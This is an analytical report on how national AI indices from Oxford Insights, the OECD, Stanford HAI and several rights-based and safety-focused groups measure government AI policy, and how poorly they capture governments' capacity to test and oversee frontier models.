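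Estimating missing values also cannot correct the index's bias towards governments that publish a lot. Researchers who look for a strategy or an ethics framework and find none would naturally record "no" rather than mark the data as missing. Levy Yeyati (2025) points out in *Are we ready for AI?* that Uruguay and Brazil, for example, document much of their digital government work in Spanish and Portuguese.

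Latin American and Caribbean countries score about 9 points lower than others on the Oxford index, even in a statistical comparison that allows for income. Levy Yeyati doesn't attribute the whole gap to bias and concludes that the region does lag behind. Poor measurement may exaggerate the gap, but the comparison cannot show by how much.

### Testing whether a ranking holds up

To test how much arbitrary choices affect an index, the OECD's handbook advises index makers to list every source of uncertainty, including the choice of indicators, the rescaling, the estimates for missing data, the weights and the formula for combining scores. They should then recalculate the index under alternative choices, find out which ones change the results most, and publish each score and rank with a range. A country might then appear as "8th, plausibly 5th to 12th". For missing data, the handbook prefers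 methods that try several plausible values for each gap, because a single estimate doesn't show how uncertain it is.

Neither the 2023 annex nor *Data Critique*'s summary of the 2024 method includes such a test, and Iida and colleagues give no ranges for 2025. The OECD has published a technical paper on its OECD.AI Index that documents how it fills gaps in the data, sets weights and combines scores, which outsiders need to know to test it. Such checks are better established outside AI. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre audits the World Intellectual Property Organization's *Global Innovation Index 2025* (2025), and its advice led the makers to put all 78 indicators on a scale of 0 to 100.

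Readers can run a crude test of the Oxford index using only the published pillar scores, by leaving out one pillar at a time, scaling up the other five in proportion, and ranking the countries again.

| Country | Published rank | Best and worst rank with one pillar left out |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 in every case |
| South Korea | 5 | 4 to 7 |
| China | 8 | 2 to 15 |
| Denmark | 11 | 3 to 14 |

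The United States' lead is solid, at least for the mix the index covers, and South Korea's position is fairly safe. China's 8th place is close to meaningless as a precise rank, because China comes 2nd if the Public Sector Adoption pillar is dropped and 15th if Development and Diffusion is dropped. Its Public Sector Adoption score is probably too low because evidence is missing. This test understates the uncertainty, since it assumes every pillar score is accurate and does not vary the indicators within each pillar.

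Comparing different indices is another, looser check. Levy Yeyati compared seven and found an average correlation of only 0.33, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The United States' rank varied by 4 places across them, China's by 31 and India's by 61. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because the indices cover different countries and aim to measure different things. But even the innovation and research measures in six of them, which should be similar, had an average correlation of only 0.58. The Oxford index and the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index agreed much more closely, with a correlation of 0.93. This is reassuring about their consistency, but both could still miss the same things.

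## What do the OECD's AI indicators measure?

The OECD has had its own AI index, the OECD.AI Index, since February 2026. The OECD's 2008 handbook advises index makers to define their subject carefully and to test how far their results depend on arbitrary choices, and this advice applies to the new index. Two other OECD sources on national AI policy are easy to mistake for the index. One is a database of policies, which contains no scores. The other is a set of scored survey questions about governments' own use of AI, which is part of a broader index of digital government.

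| | Policy database | OECD.AI Index | AI component of the Digital Government Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Entries on individual policies and programmes | 28 indicators under five headings | Governments' answers to a survey |
| Coverage | More than 80 jurisdictions and organisations | OECD members | 36 of the 38 OECD members, and some candidates for membership |
| Period | Continuous | 2023 and 2024 | January 2023 to December 2024 |
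| Scores | No | Yes | Yes |

### The policy database

The OECD calls its publicly searchable database the Global AI Initiative Database or, on some pages, the policy navigator. The entry for the OECD's own AI index shows how a policy can be added. A "national contact point", presumably an official appointed by a government for this job, added the entry on 9 July 2025, and an OECD analyst updated it the same day (OECD, 2025). OECD staff therefore look at at least some entries, but readers can't tell what the analyst checked.

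The entry for the index has a short description, a category, a status, a start year (2023) and whether the initiative is binding. Its status is "Proposed or under development", although the OECD published the index in February 2026. Other entries have more fields. The one for the OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence* also lists the type of initiative, the sectors it targets, the OECD principles it serves and links to documents. Neither entry has a field for funding, staffing or results. To find out how many people a new AI office employs, a reader has to follow the links, and the government may not have published the number.

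The database is still useful. In the *Executive Summary* of a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, the author calls the OECD's site the world's best source of information on public policies for AI. The author then used it to ask whether governments evaluate their AI programmes and whether those evaluations are credible and independent, questions that can't be settled from a list of initiatives alone.

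*Initiatives by 62 Governments According to the OECD.AI Website* finds that governments listed strategies most often, followed by funded initiatives and new governance bodies. Some entries are decades old. Belgium listed a research and development programme from 1986, and Australia listed a 1991 scheme that pays for researchers and companies to work together. Both may well support AI today. But a government that defines AI policy broadly will list more initiatives than one that defines it narrowly, so the number of entries for a country reflects its reporting habits as much as its policies.

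For oversight, the most useful OECD field is the one that separates binding measures from voluntary ones. The Oxford index blurs this distinction by giving credit for both laws and guidance. But the OECD field would record a binding rule on facial recognition and a binding duty to hand over a frontier model's test results in the same way, so a researcher would have to read the law to tell them apart.

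The Hiroshima entry comes closest to covering frontier models. It describes a voluntary reporting framework that the G7 launched for organisations developing advanced AI systems. The reports should make it easier to compare how developers reduce risks. However, they contain only what the companies chose to disclose, and the framework gives governments no power to require more.

### The OECD.AI Index

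The index tracks how countries carry out one document, the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence. According to the OECD, the Recommendation's ten principles date from 2019, and governments updated them in May 2024. Five of the ten are recommendations to policymakers, and each of these became a component of the index. The OECD lists them as:

1. investing in AI research and development
2. fostering an inclusive ecosystem that enables AI
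3. shaping an enabling and interoperable governance and policy environment for AI
4. building human capacity and preparing for changes in the labour market
5. international co-operation for trustworthy AI.

Each component has sub-components, each with at least one indicator. The OECD took some of the 28 indicators from its AI Policy Observatory's existing data and developed others. It prefers AI-specific data to the general statistics that many readiness indices rely on, such as broadband subscriptions.

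The headings on governance and international co-operation matter most for oversight. Under the governance heading, an "enabling" environment makes it easier to develop and use AI, and "interoperable" rules work together across borders. Duties on frontier developers could fit under this heading, but its wording does not call for them. Co-operation "for trustworthy AI" could cover technical standards, aid projects and joint tests of frontier models, tasks that require very different abilities. A country could act on both recommendations without employing anyone who can test a model.

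Two of the index's data points come from the digital government survey, and both concern the state's own computing. The OECD's *Digital Government Index and Open, Useful and Re-usable Data Index* (2026) identifies them as a government's strategic approach to cloud infrastructure and the central government's use of AI in internal processes, public services and policymaking. The second measures whether ministries have adopted AI, but not how carefully they chose it or whether they checked it afterwards.

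There is more reason to trust the OECD index's method than the Oxford index's. The OECD's technical paper sets out the weights and, according to a summary by NRAT, Ukraine's national repository of academic texts, the OECD also reports the kind of robustness checks that the 2025 Oxford report lacks. However, an index could pass all of those checks without covering frontier models at all.

According to NRAT's summary, the main result is that scores vary widely across both countries and components. The OECD gives each component and each country its own page, so readers can easily see the scores behind the total. The scores cover 2023 and 2024, and the OECD dates its data update to 19 February 2026, so even the newest results were more than a year old when published.

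The OECD designed the index to monitor how countries implement the Recommendation, so that policymakers can see where they are relatively strong and where they could improve. The OECD says the index is not a country ranking, an absolute measure of implementation or a measure of overall AI readiness. It also warns that indicators and data may change from year to year, which makes trends hard to interpret.

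It is reasonable to check whether governments follow the Recommendation they adopted, and a tool for doing that need not cover everything a government might do about AI. But if the scores are only relative, a country can score well by doing slightly more than its peers. If every member did nothing on an indicator, none would score below the others. Although the OECD does not intend a ranking, readers can still use the scores to rank countries.

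While developing the index, the OECD aimed to cover as many countries as possible and to capture things that other indices missed, such as trust and AI's environmental impact, according to its *AI Index* page. It also wanted the index to inform a planned 2024 review of the principles. But the technical paper came out 21 months after governments had updated the principles, and the index covers only OECD members. That leaves out China, which has several leading AI developers. The OECD hopes to add other countries that have signed up to the Recommendation as comparable data become available.

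### The AI component of the Digital Government Index

The OECD's Digital Government Index scores how well governments have laid the foundations for using digital technology and data across the public sector. It covers policies and initiatives. The OECD notes that it does not measure how digital particular services are or how many people use them. The average score rose from 0.61 out of 1 in 2023 to 0.70 in 2025. The OECD reports progress on AI mostly under "proactiveness", a government's ability to anticipate what people need from its services.

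In the OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026), a separate AI component scores how well central governments are prepared to use AI "strategically and responsibly". The scored questions cover:

- whether the country has a strategy for AI in government, and how openly officials drew it up
- guardrails, such as oversight bodies and ethical advisory bodies
- transparency about the algorithms that government uses
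- how widely government uses AI in its operations, policymaking and services.

The survey also had an annex of open questions on AI, which the OECD used for context and did not score.

France has everything that the component measures, and Estonia, South Korea and the United Kingdom have also scored consistently well. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, probably adds little or nothing to the country's score, because the questions are about the state's own use of AI.

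The counts of individual safeguards are more informative than the scores.

| What governments report | OECD countries, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Using AI in at least one area of government | 35 |
| An institution responsible for governing AI in the public sector | 30 |
| Risk assessments required before deployment | 14 |
| Internal review committees | 12 |
| Audits after deployment | 11 |
| A formal standard for algorithmic transparency | 11 |
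| Mechanisms for citizens' feedback or complaints | 8 |
| An open register of algorithms | 6 |

Almost every government in the survey uses AI and most have put somebody in charge of it, but fewer than half require anyone to assess the risks first. The OECD also finds that oversight and advisory bodies focus more on guidance than on enforcement. These bodies vary a lot. The OECD's examples include Spain's AI supervision agency, whose mandate under the EU's AI Act covers public and private users, and the Czech Committee for AI, a permanent body that advises and co-ordinates. Both count equally under an indicator that records only whether a government has a responsible institution.

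"Oversight" has yet another meaning in the same chapter. Twelve of the 36 countries have used AI to strengthen oversight and accountability, which means that they use AI to do the overseeing. Brazil's Alice system looks for signs of fraud and error in public procurement. In 2023 it analysed nearly 191,000 purchases and led to 203 audits of contracts worth the equivalent of €4.15 billion. Someone who saw only a dataset entry saying that Brazil uses AI in "oversight and accountability" could easily think it referred to oversight of AI.

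Governments in 64% of OECD countries also use generative AI, which produces text or images, for at least one purpose. Some rely on commercial products such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. Others run open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on their own machines. This gives officials direct access to the model, which is one thing an evaluator needs, but only once the developer has published the weights.

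The survey, which governments answered in 2025, covers policies in place between 1 January 2023 and 31 December 2024. Canada and Switzerland published strategies for AI in government in 2025, too late to count. Many of the AI Act's requirements did not yet apply, and the OECD expects EU members' scores to rise as these take effect. The EU's rules for general-purpose models also fall outside the period, although a survey of governments' own use of AI would have had little reason to cover them.

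Germany and the United States have no scores because they did not take part in the survey, and they have no data for 2023 either. The United States is the most serious gap for anyone interested in frontier models, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies. The missing scores also affect the OECD.AI Index, which covers all OECD members and takes two data points from this survey. For Germany and the United States, the OECD must have found those values elsewhere, estimated them or done without them.

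### Governments reporting on themselves

The policy database and the Digital Government Index both depend on what governments tell the OECD, and the OECD.AI Index uses some of the same answers. Officials know about internal rules and committees that no outside researcher could find, so a survey avoids some of the Oxford index's bias towards governments that publish a lot. OECD staff also helped validate the survey data.

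Officials also do not appear to have claimed every safeguard they could. Only 14 of 36 countries reported that they require risk assessments, and only six reported an open register of algorithms. Governments could have stretched a definition to answer yes to either question, and some may have, but most evidently did not. A public register is also easy to check, which may discourage false claims about having one.

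Audits are harder to check from outside. A government that audits one chatbot a year and one that audits every system it buys could both truthfully report that they conduct audits. Readers would not learn from either answer what the auditors found or whether a ministry switched anything off as a result. Governments can also decline to answer, as Germany and the United States did.

Governments influence the OECD's AI index before they fill in any forms, because the OECD consults them while developing it. On the early project page, the OECD presented a "government-endorsed methodology" as one of the index's selling points. During development, it took the method and results five times to its working party on AI governance, where national delegates sit. Its expert group, which met eight times over two years, also included academics and others from outside government. This consultation makes governments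 more likely to accept the results and act on them. It also gives countries a say in how they will be measured, and a delegate has little reason to argue for an indicator on which their own country would score zero. That incentive is not evidence that anyone kept an indicator out.

Confidentiality would also limit what governments could report in a survey about frontier models, as it limits what they can submit to Oxford Insights. The OECD's analysts would be unable to tell a thorough test from a superficial one.

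### The three sources and the five parts of oversight capacity

The table shows the content in each source that comes closest to each part of oversight capacity.

| Part of oversight capacity | Policy database | OECD.AI Index | Survey behind the Digital Government Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power to demand information | Whether a measure is binding | The component on governance and policy environment | Rules for ministries that use AI |
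| Access to models, including before release | An entry on voluntary reporting by developers | Possibly international co-operation, if it includes joint testing | Use of models already on the market |
| Staff able to test them | New governance bodies, without their size | The component on human capacity | Training for civil servants, which 32 countries offer |
| Computing power and tools | Entries on platforms and infrastructure | Cloud strategy | Cloud strategy |
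| A route from a finding to a decision | Links to laws that may contain one | Possibly governance, if it includes enforcement | Review committees and audits for the state's own systems |

Of the three, the database is the most useful for examining a particular country, because it can lead to the text of a law. It is the least useful for comparing countries, since governments differ in what they report. The OECD.AI Index is better for comparison because it uses the same indicators for each country, but a governance score does not show which powers a regulator has over a developer.

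The survey comes closest to testing oversight, although it covers AI systems that governments use rather than frontier models. It asks whether somebody must assess a system before use, whether a committee reviews it and whether auditors return to it later. Those are good questions to ask about a frontier model as well. But a government can stop using its own systems whenever it likes, while to examine a frontier model it may first have to persuade or compel a private company, often in another country, to give government staff access.

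## What do the government sections of the Stanford AI Index measure?

Stanford's annual AI Index report gives countries no overall score, but its separate Vibrancy Tool does. Both come from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, which seems to have been warier of rankings in the past. *Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, a web page that looks like an older description of the tool, calls single rankings of countries "notoriously tricky" and leaves readers to choose the weights. The 2024 release still lets readers choose, but it also has default weights that produce a default ranking.

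Most of the annual report's data on governments is in chapter 8 of the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026).

| What Stanford HAI counts | Coverage | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| National AI strategies | Worldwide | A map of adoption by year |
| AI laws passed | G20 countries | None in 2016, 11 in 2025 |
| AI laws passed by states | United States | Fewer than 10 in 2020, 150 in 2025 |
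| Federal AI regulations | United States | 1 in 2016, 58 in 2025 |
| Witnesses at congressional hearings on AI | United States | 5 in 2017, 102 in 2025 |
| Public spending on AI | United States and Europe, separately | $20.4 billion and $3.7 billion over 2013–2024 |
| State-backed AI supercomputers | World regions | 3 in Europe and Central Asia in 2018, 44 in 2025 |

Three of the seven rows cover only the United States, so they can't show how it compares with any other country.

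### National strategies

More than half of the strategies governments adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies, and recent additions to the map include Ethiopia, Nepal and Costa Rica. The data show what governments have published, not whether they have carried it out. Stanford HAI advises readers to treat the results as "policy intent rather than actual progress". It describes implementation and stronger regulatory capacity as the next challenge, and the map can't track either.

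The strategy data come from Oxford Insights, with additions by Stanford's team, so the Stanford report does not independently confirm the Oxford index when both list a country as having a strategy. If Oxford Insights missed a strategy that a government had published only in its own language, Stanford HAI would probably repeat the mistake unless its staff happened to notice. The same would happen if Oxford Insights accepted a thin ministerial paper as a national strategy, which would also raise the country's score on the Oxford index.

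### Laws and regulations

Stanford HAI's G20 count uses data from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital legislation, and includes only laws that have passed. Between 2016 and 2025 the United States passed 25, South Korea 17, the UK 6 and China 1. Stanford HAI warns that a large bill with several AI provisions counts once, and that one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones.

The totals also depend on the method, which has changed since the 2025 edition. In their 2024 paper on the Vibrancy Tool, Fattorini and colleagues counted 23 American laws for 2017 to 2023 alone. The new total is 25, but the two figures come from different methods, so the small difference between them doesn't show that Congress almost stopped legislating on AI.

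China's total of one law shows another limit of the count. Stanford HAI's timeline of 2025 events, in the same chapter, includes final rules from Chinese regulators that require labels on AI-generated content. These rules are mandatory but missing from the count, presumably because regulators made them. The European Union is a G20 member but has no entry in the chart. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models, which include risk assessments, appear in the timeline but apparently not in the totals. These duties are among the few rules anywhere that give a public authority some power over frontier developers.

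Counting laws also hides whether they strengthen or weaken oversight. Suppose Avia and Borea, the two invented countries, start with no AI laws, and each passes one requiring developers to hand over test results for their most capable models before release. A year later, Avia passes a second law that repeals the first and forbids regulators to ask for such results. Avia would now rank above Borea in a chart of AI laws, with a count of 2 to Borea's 1, although only Borea's government can demand the results.

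Something similar happened in the American count of federal regulations, which includes executive orders as well as agency rules. The Executive Office of the President issued 28 of the 58 regulations counted for 2025. Early that year, the Trump administration revoked a 2023 order by President Biden that had included reporting requirements for advanced models. One of the 2025 regulations that Stanford HAI describes is the replacement order, which told agencies to suspend or rescind conflicting actions taken under the old one. Another is an export rule on advanced chips and some model weights, which the administration rescinded in May. A reader who saw only the total might think that federal regulation tightened in 2025.

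At state level, Stanford HAI counts every enacted bill whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". This method is consistent but misses laws that use other terms. The count presumably includes one for California's SB 53, which places duties on frontier developers, and one for Montana's Right to Compute Act, which restricts the government's power to limit people's use of computing resources. It would also include the 2025 bill that postponed the main deadlines in Colorado's AI law, if that bill contained the phrase.

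A rising count is still useful as a sign of where legislators are active, but Stanford HAI's short descriptions of individual laws are more informative. It highlights four laws from 2025, including an American law against non-consensual intimate images, including deepfakes. The other three are general AI laws in Italy, Japan and South Korea, and their descriptions are mostly about national coordination, support for research and industry, and principles for trustworthy AI. None of the four descriptions mentions government testing of frontier models.

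### Mentions in legislatures and witnesses in Congress

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) had sections on how often legislators mention AI worldwide and in US congressional committees, but the 2026 chapter has no such count. The 2024 Vibrancy Tool includes the number of times AI comes up in a country's governmental and parliamentary proceedings. The UK had the most mentions in 2023, the year it hosted the first international AI Safety Summit.

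More mentions mean AI has become a bigger political topic. But a minister who boasts about a new data centre adds as much to the count as a member of parliament who asks whether anyone has tested a dangerous model. Parliaments that sit for more days or publish fuller transcripts probably have more mentions.

For the United States, the 2026 chapter gives the number of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI, which was 5 in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Industry's share rose from 13% in the 115th Congress (2017 and 2018) to 37% in the 119th, which began in 2025. Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group of witnesses in its highlights, but in its chart the "other" category, which includes civil society and non-profit organisations, is slightly larger at 38%.

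The fall in government witnesses, from 35% to 10%, may matter more for oversight than the rise in industry witnesses. About ten of the year's 102 witnesses came from government and about 38 from industry. Officials who had tested a model could tell Congress what they found, whereas company witnesses would be describing their own products. Stanford HAI gives an innocent explanation for industry's growing share, which is that private companies now build most frontier models and know most about them. It adds that companies may also have become more active in shaping policy.

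Hearings can be part of oversight, since members of Congress can press a company in public on its safety tests, and a bad answer may lead to a bill. But the count doesn't show what members asked, whether the witness answered or what happened next. Stanford HAI sorts witnesses by subject. "General AI governance" drew the most between 2017 and 2025, with 113, followed by national security and defence with 74. Testing frontier models has no separate category, so readers can't tell how many witnesses discussed it.

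### Public spending

Stanford HAI estimates public spending on AI from procurement and grant records. The American total is about $20.4 billion, including $15.9 billion in grants, $3.9 billion in contracts, and $650 million in more flexible agreements outside the normal contracting rules. The European total is $3.7 billion, of which the UK accounts for $1.6 billion and Germany, the next largest, for $505 million. The European figures cover only contracts, because grant data are not consistently available there, and they often record the maximum value of a long-term purchasing agreement instead of what the government spent. Stanford HAI presents the American and European figures separately because they aren't comparable.

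The money mostly goes to buying AI and paying for research. The Department of Defense accounts for 73% of American spending on contracts and the flexible agreements, while most grants come from health and science agencies. The breakdowns are by agency in the United States and by type of public body in Europe, not by purpose, so they wouldn't distinguish a contract to test a frontier model from one to build a logistics system. The European data also probably miss much of the cost of an AI safety institute, because salaries for a government's own staff aren't contracts, so a government could double its testing team without changing its total.

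### AI sovereignty

Stanford HAI defines AI sovereignty as a state's capacity to make its own decisions about developing, deploying and governing AI. The definition includes governance, which brings it close to oversight. A government that depends entirely on foreign companies for its AI has less leverage over them. But most of the data are about what a country owns or builds in five areas: computing infrastructure, data, models, applications and talent.

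Computing infrastructure is the area most relevant to oversight, because evaluators need computing power. Using data from the research organisation Epoch AI, Stanford HAI counts 85 public or public-private AI supercomputers in China, 44 in Europe and Central Asia and 41 in North America. The count doesn't show whether a testing team can use any of them. Private companies own most of the world's large AI clusters and help build some of the public ones. OpenAI's Stargate project has partnerships in the UK, India, South Korea and elsewhere. A government that relies on a frontier developer for its national infrastructure may find it harder to be strict with that developer, although the chapter has no data on this.

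The other areas have weaker links to oversight. Stanford HAI counts 1,618 AI models from the United States by 2025, 849 from China and 229 from the UK, but a government can test models without having its own, and the UK's AI Security Institute has tested models that American companies built. Data localisation rules, which require certain data to stay in a country or restrict its transfer abroad, rose steeply after 2016, with 77 in East Asia and the Pacific. They give governments some control over data but none over what a frontier model can do. The talent figures track leading AI authors and inventors as they move between regions, but don't show how many work for a government.

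### The Vibrancy Tool's policy pillar

The Vibrancy Tool scores countries on three of these topics. In the 2024 release, the Policy and Governance pillar makes up 11.43% of a country's total score by default, according to Fattorini and colleagues.

| Indicator | Share of the pillar | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| A national AI strategy exists | 38.46% | 4.4% |
| AI laws passed | 38.46% | 4.4% |
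| AI mentions in legislative proceedings | 23.08% | 2.6% |

Four senior members of the AI Index team each proposed weights, and the tool uses the median. They gave the policy pillar 4 out of 10, compared with 10 for research and development, partly because the pillar lacked other useful measures, such as dedicated government budgets for AI. In that release, the strategy indicator was a yes or no based on the team's own web search, so it did not simply copy Oxford Insights' answer.

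The tool uses figures for one calendar year at a time and scales each indicator from 0 to 100. Suppose the most active country passed five AI laws that year and the least active passed none. Avia's one law, the repeal, would score 20 points on that indicator and add about 0.88 points to its total. In the 2023 ranking, only 0.18 points separated the United Arab Emirates in fifth place (22.72) from France in sixth (22.54), so abolishing a safety duty could lift a country by a rank. Creating the duty a year earlier would have added the same 0.88 points to Avia's total if the most active country had also passed five laws that year.

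If a user set every pillar except policy and governance to zero with the tool's sliders, it would still rank countries by their strategies, laws and mentions of AI. Stanford also offers a ready-made sub-index for policy, governance and public engagement, which the United States led in 2023 with 63.14 points, just ahead of the UK with 60.21. This sub-index adds three social media measures to the policy indicators, including how positive people's posts about AI are. If the default pillar weights carry over, social media makes up a third of the score.

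Fattorini and colleagues mention the UK's AI safety institute when they discuss the country's third place overall, but none of the tool's 42 indicators records whether a country has such an institute. The Responsible AI pillar counts papers submitted to six academic conferences, so it measures the work of a country's researchers, not its government.

*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer release with data up to 2024 and fewer indicators. According to AffairsCloud's *Stanford’s Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*, a summary for exam candidates, the list fell from 42 indicators to 23, though a policy and governance pillar remains. The UK now ranks fifth. In the same summary, India rises from seventh in 2023 to third, but the 2024 release had ranked India fourth for 2023, so part of the apparent rise comes from the new method.

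### Government testing in the responsible AI chapter

Chapter 3 of the 2026 report, *Responsible AI* (Stanford HAI, 2026), maps AI safety institutes but does not report how many models they have tested, how many staff they employ or whether developers gave them access before release. The map uses data from All Tech Is Human, a non-profit organisation, and sorts countries into those with an operating institute, those developing one, and those that belong to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes without having their own. Stanford HAI describes the institutes in the UK, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Israel as fully operational.

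Stanford HAI's map lists Australia as a network member without a formal institute, while Iida and colleagues credit it with a domestic one in the Oxford index. The two teams may have checked at different times or disagreed about when a plan counts as an institute. Sources can differ even on whether a country has a testing body, a basic fact about oversight.

The chapter's test results come from non-government sources, including HELM Safety, a set of benchmarks from Stanford researchers, and AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons. In AILuminate, nearly every system's safety score fell when testers tried to get around its safeguards. Stanford HAI also finds that developers run their own tests but rarely report results on a shared set of safety benchmarks. Government findings would therefore be especially valuable, since an institute with access could examine what companies don't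 publish.

The chapter also covers international commitments. Only Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan endorsed every major global AI governance initiative that Stanford HAI recorded from 2019 to 2025. The UK and the United States are not on that list because they declined to sign the declaration at the 2025 Paris summit, yet both have institutes that Stanford HAI considers fully operational. Italy endorsed every initiative, but Stanford HAI does not name it among the countries that have an institute or are developing one.

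Stanford HAI comes closest to addressing oversight capacity in a single sentence, where it says the EU AI Office combines evaluation with enforcement powers under the AI Act. The map's categories don't reflect such powers, so an institute that developers can turn away would get the same colour as one that could compel them to cooperate.

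## Do indices built around rights or safety come closer to measuring oversight?

Stanford HAI's map leaves out enforcement powers, which readers might expect a governance index to record. Governance indices tend to stress legal, regulatory and ethical matters, according to Puerta Pereira, and these are closer to oversight than broadband subscriptions or social media posts. Two of the four indices below start from human rights and democratic values. A group of Beijing institutes produces the other two, one of which focuses on AI safety.

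### The AI and Democratic Values Index

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research organisation that also campaigns on AI policy, has published the *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* index every year since 2021. Its stated purpose is to compare national AI policies and assess how well they align with democratic values (CAIDP, 2025). The 2026 edition sorts 90 countries into five tiers using 12 metrics, according to *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance* by CAIDP's executive director, Rotenberg (2026). Researchers answer each metric with yes, partly or no.

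Seven of the 12 metrics measure whether a country has endorsed or implemented an international text, such as the OECD's AI principles, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or the Council of Europe's AI treaty. The rest cover public participation, access to policy documents, algorithmic transparency, and whether the country has an independent AI agency.

The agency metric comes closest to oversight. Independence matters because a regulator inside the ministry that promotes AI may be slow to criticise it. But an independent agency could be a privacy regulator that has never examined a frontier model. Rotenberg lists Canada's Privacy Commissioner, who has investigated OpenAI and the facial recognition company Clearview AI, among the country's strengths. Such an investigation puts legal pressure on a frontier developer, but a privacy regulator focuses on how the company handles personal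 data, and the model could be dangerous in ways unrelated to privacy.

Canada is in the top tier, yet CAIDP recommends that it "ensure independent oversight of AI systems". Parliament also failed to pass Canada's main AI bill. According to Rotenberg, a country that excludes civil society from policymaking cannot reach the top tier. The index therefore has a minimum standard for public participation but apparently none for independent oversight, so a country can make up for weak oversight with higher scores elsewhere.

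The UK is also in the top tier, and Rotenberg lists the AI Security Institute, under its old name, first among the country's strengths. None of the 12 metrics covers model testing, so the UK might have reached the same tier without the institute. The United States fell to the third tier. Rotenberg's reasons include the revocation of President Biden's AI order and the end of AI safety research programmes at federal agencies, which both bear on oversight. They also include withdrawal from international organisations, which mostly doesn't.

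Rotenberg says the index relies on "objective, verifiable actions by national governments". That description fits signatures, which anyone can check, better than it fits judgments about whether a country has implemented a set of principles. CAIDP also has a stake in one of its metrics, since it helped draft the Council of Europe treaty, campaigned for it, and now gives countries credit for endorsing it.

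Governments follow the results. Herald Business reports that South Korea's science minister announced the country's top-tier rating in 2021 and that the country lost it in the 2026 edition.

CAIDP's recommendations go further than its metrics. In 2025 it called for human oversight throughout an AI system's life, including a "termination obligation", a duty to shut down a system that people can no longer control. A government would need a good deal of oversight capacity to enforce that duty. But most of the metrics still record support for principles. Yoder and Randolph (2025), who work on the index, say in *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index* that principles such as transparency and accountability now have near-global support, and that the slow pace of implementation and enforcement remains the key challenge.

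### The Global Index on Responsible AI

The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, published the second edition of this index in July 2026. The index is meant to measure countries' commitments, capacities and progress towards AI that respects human rights.

The first edition of the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024) covered 138 countries and 19 themes. A researcher in each country answered 1,862 questions, 98 for each theme, about government frameworks, government actions and the work of universities, companies and civil society.

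Two of the themes sound like oversight of frontier models. "Human oversight and determination" is about people keeping control of decisions that AI makes or supports. For example, a 2022 change to Croatia's labour law requires human involvement in automated decisions on digital work platforms. Being able to have a person review a dismissal is a valuable protection for a worker, but it doesn't depend on anyone in government having tested the software. "Safety, accuracy and reliability" is closer, although a country can have a framework on reliable AI without a body that checks reliability.

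Adams and colleagues then adjusted the scores with a coefficient for how effective each government is. They built it from World Bank and Freedom House data on the rule of law, regulatory quality, government effectiveness, corruption, freedom of expression and freedom of association. Suppose Avia and Borea pass identical AI safety laws that earn 60 points each, and the coefficient is a simple multiplier of 0.9 for Avia and 0.5 for Borea. Avia keeps 54 points and Borea 30, because a law does less where courts are weak or officials take bribes.

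This is better than counting documents. But the coefficient measures how well a government works in general, and most well-run governments have never tried to test a frontier model. Avia would keep its 54 points even if none of its officials understood how such a test works.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge these limits. Like the second edition, the first doesn't assess how effective the frameworks it finds are, and it uses government actions and the World Bank and Freedom House data as proxies. It also doesn't measure the actions or impacts of large technology and AI companies, including frontier developers.

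The second edition covers 135 countries and evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. The Global Center on AI Governance announced the results in *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, which describes a new structure of five dimensions and three pillars. One pillar, "Enabling Conditions", may partly replace the old coefficient. Local experts again collected the evidence, which should reduce the bias against countries that publish little in English. According to the center's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026), a network of more than 150 researchers gathered and validated the evidence.

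The most useful change for anyone interested in oversight is a clearer line between having a framework and implementing it.

| Finding in the 2026 edition | Share |
|---|---|
| Active frameworks with evidence of implementation, worldwide | 55% |
| Active frameworks with evidence of implementation, Global South | 45% |
| Framework cases that are non-binding, Global North | 42% |
| Framework cases that are non-binding, Global South | 78% |
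| Countries that require disclosure of government AI systems | 18% |

Readiness rankings that award points for a strategy hide these differences. In the first edition, Adams and colleagues found that 79% of the 34 countries scoring between 25 and 50 had a national AI strategy but were far from showing adequate capacity to ensure responsible AI. Even in the new edition, "implementation" is a broad category that can include a public consultation, a budget line or a monitoring system, so evidence of implementation does not necessarily mean that anyone has inspected anything.

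The Center also objects that governments treat AI safety as a technical problem and neglect harm to people. It found credible evidence of government misuse of AI in 35 countries, while only 49 countries have frameworks on AI-enabled misinformation and violence. That is a reasonable complaint from a rights organisation, but it makes the index unlikely to show which governments have the technical skill to examine frontier models. The United States scores 53.34, just ahead of the Kyrgyz Republic on 51.64, and Singapore, which has an AI safety institute, scores 45.21. These scores may be fair for rights protection, but they would be very strange as a measure of how well governments can test AI.

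### The AGILE Index

*AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scores 40 countries on 43 indicators, grouped into four pillars: AI development, the governance environment, governance instruments and governance effectiveness. The index is based on the principle that "the level of governance should match the level of development", and is meant to help governments see how mature their AI governance is and where it falls short.

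The principle is sensible, since a country with several frontier developers needs more oversight than one with none. But the development pillar raises a country's total score for having a strong AI industry, whether or not the government supervises it. All 40 countries now have a national AI strategy, so the strategy indicator no longer distinguishes between them, at least if it records only whether a strategy exists.

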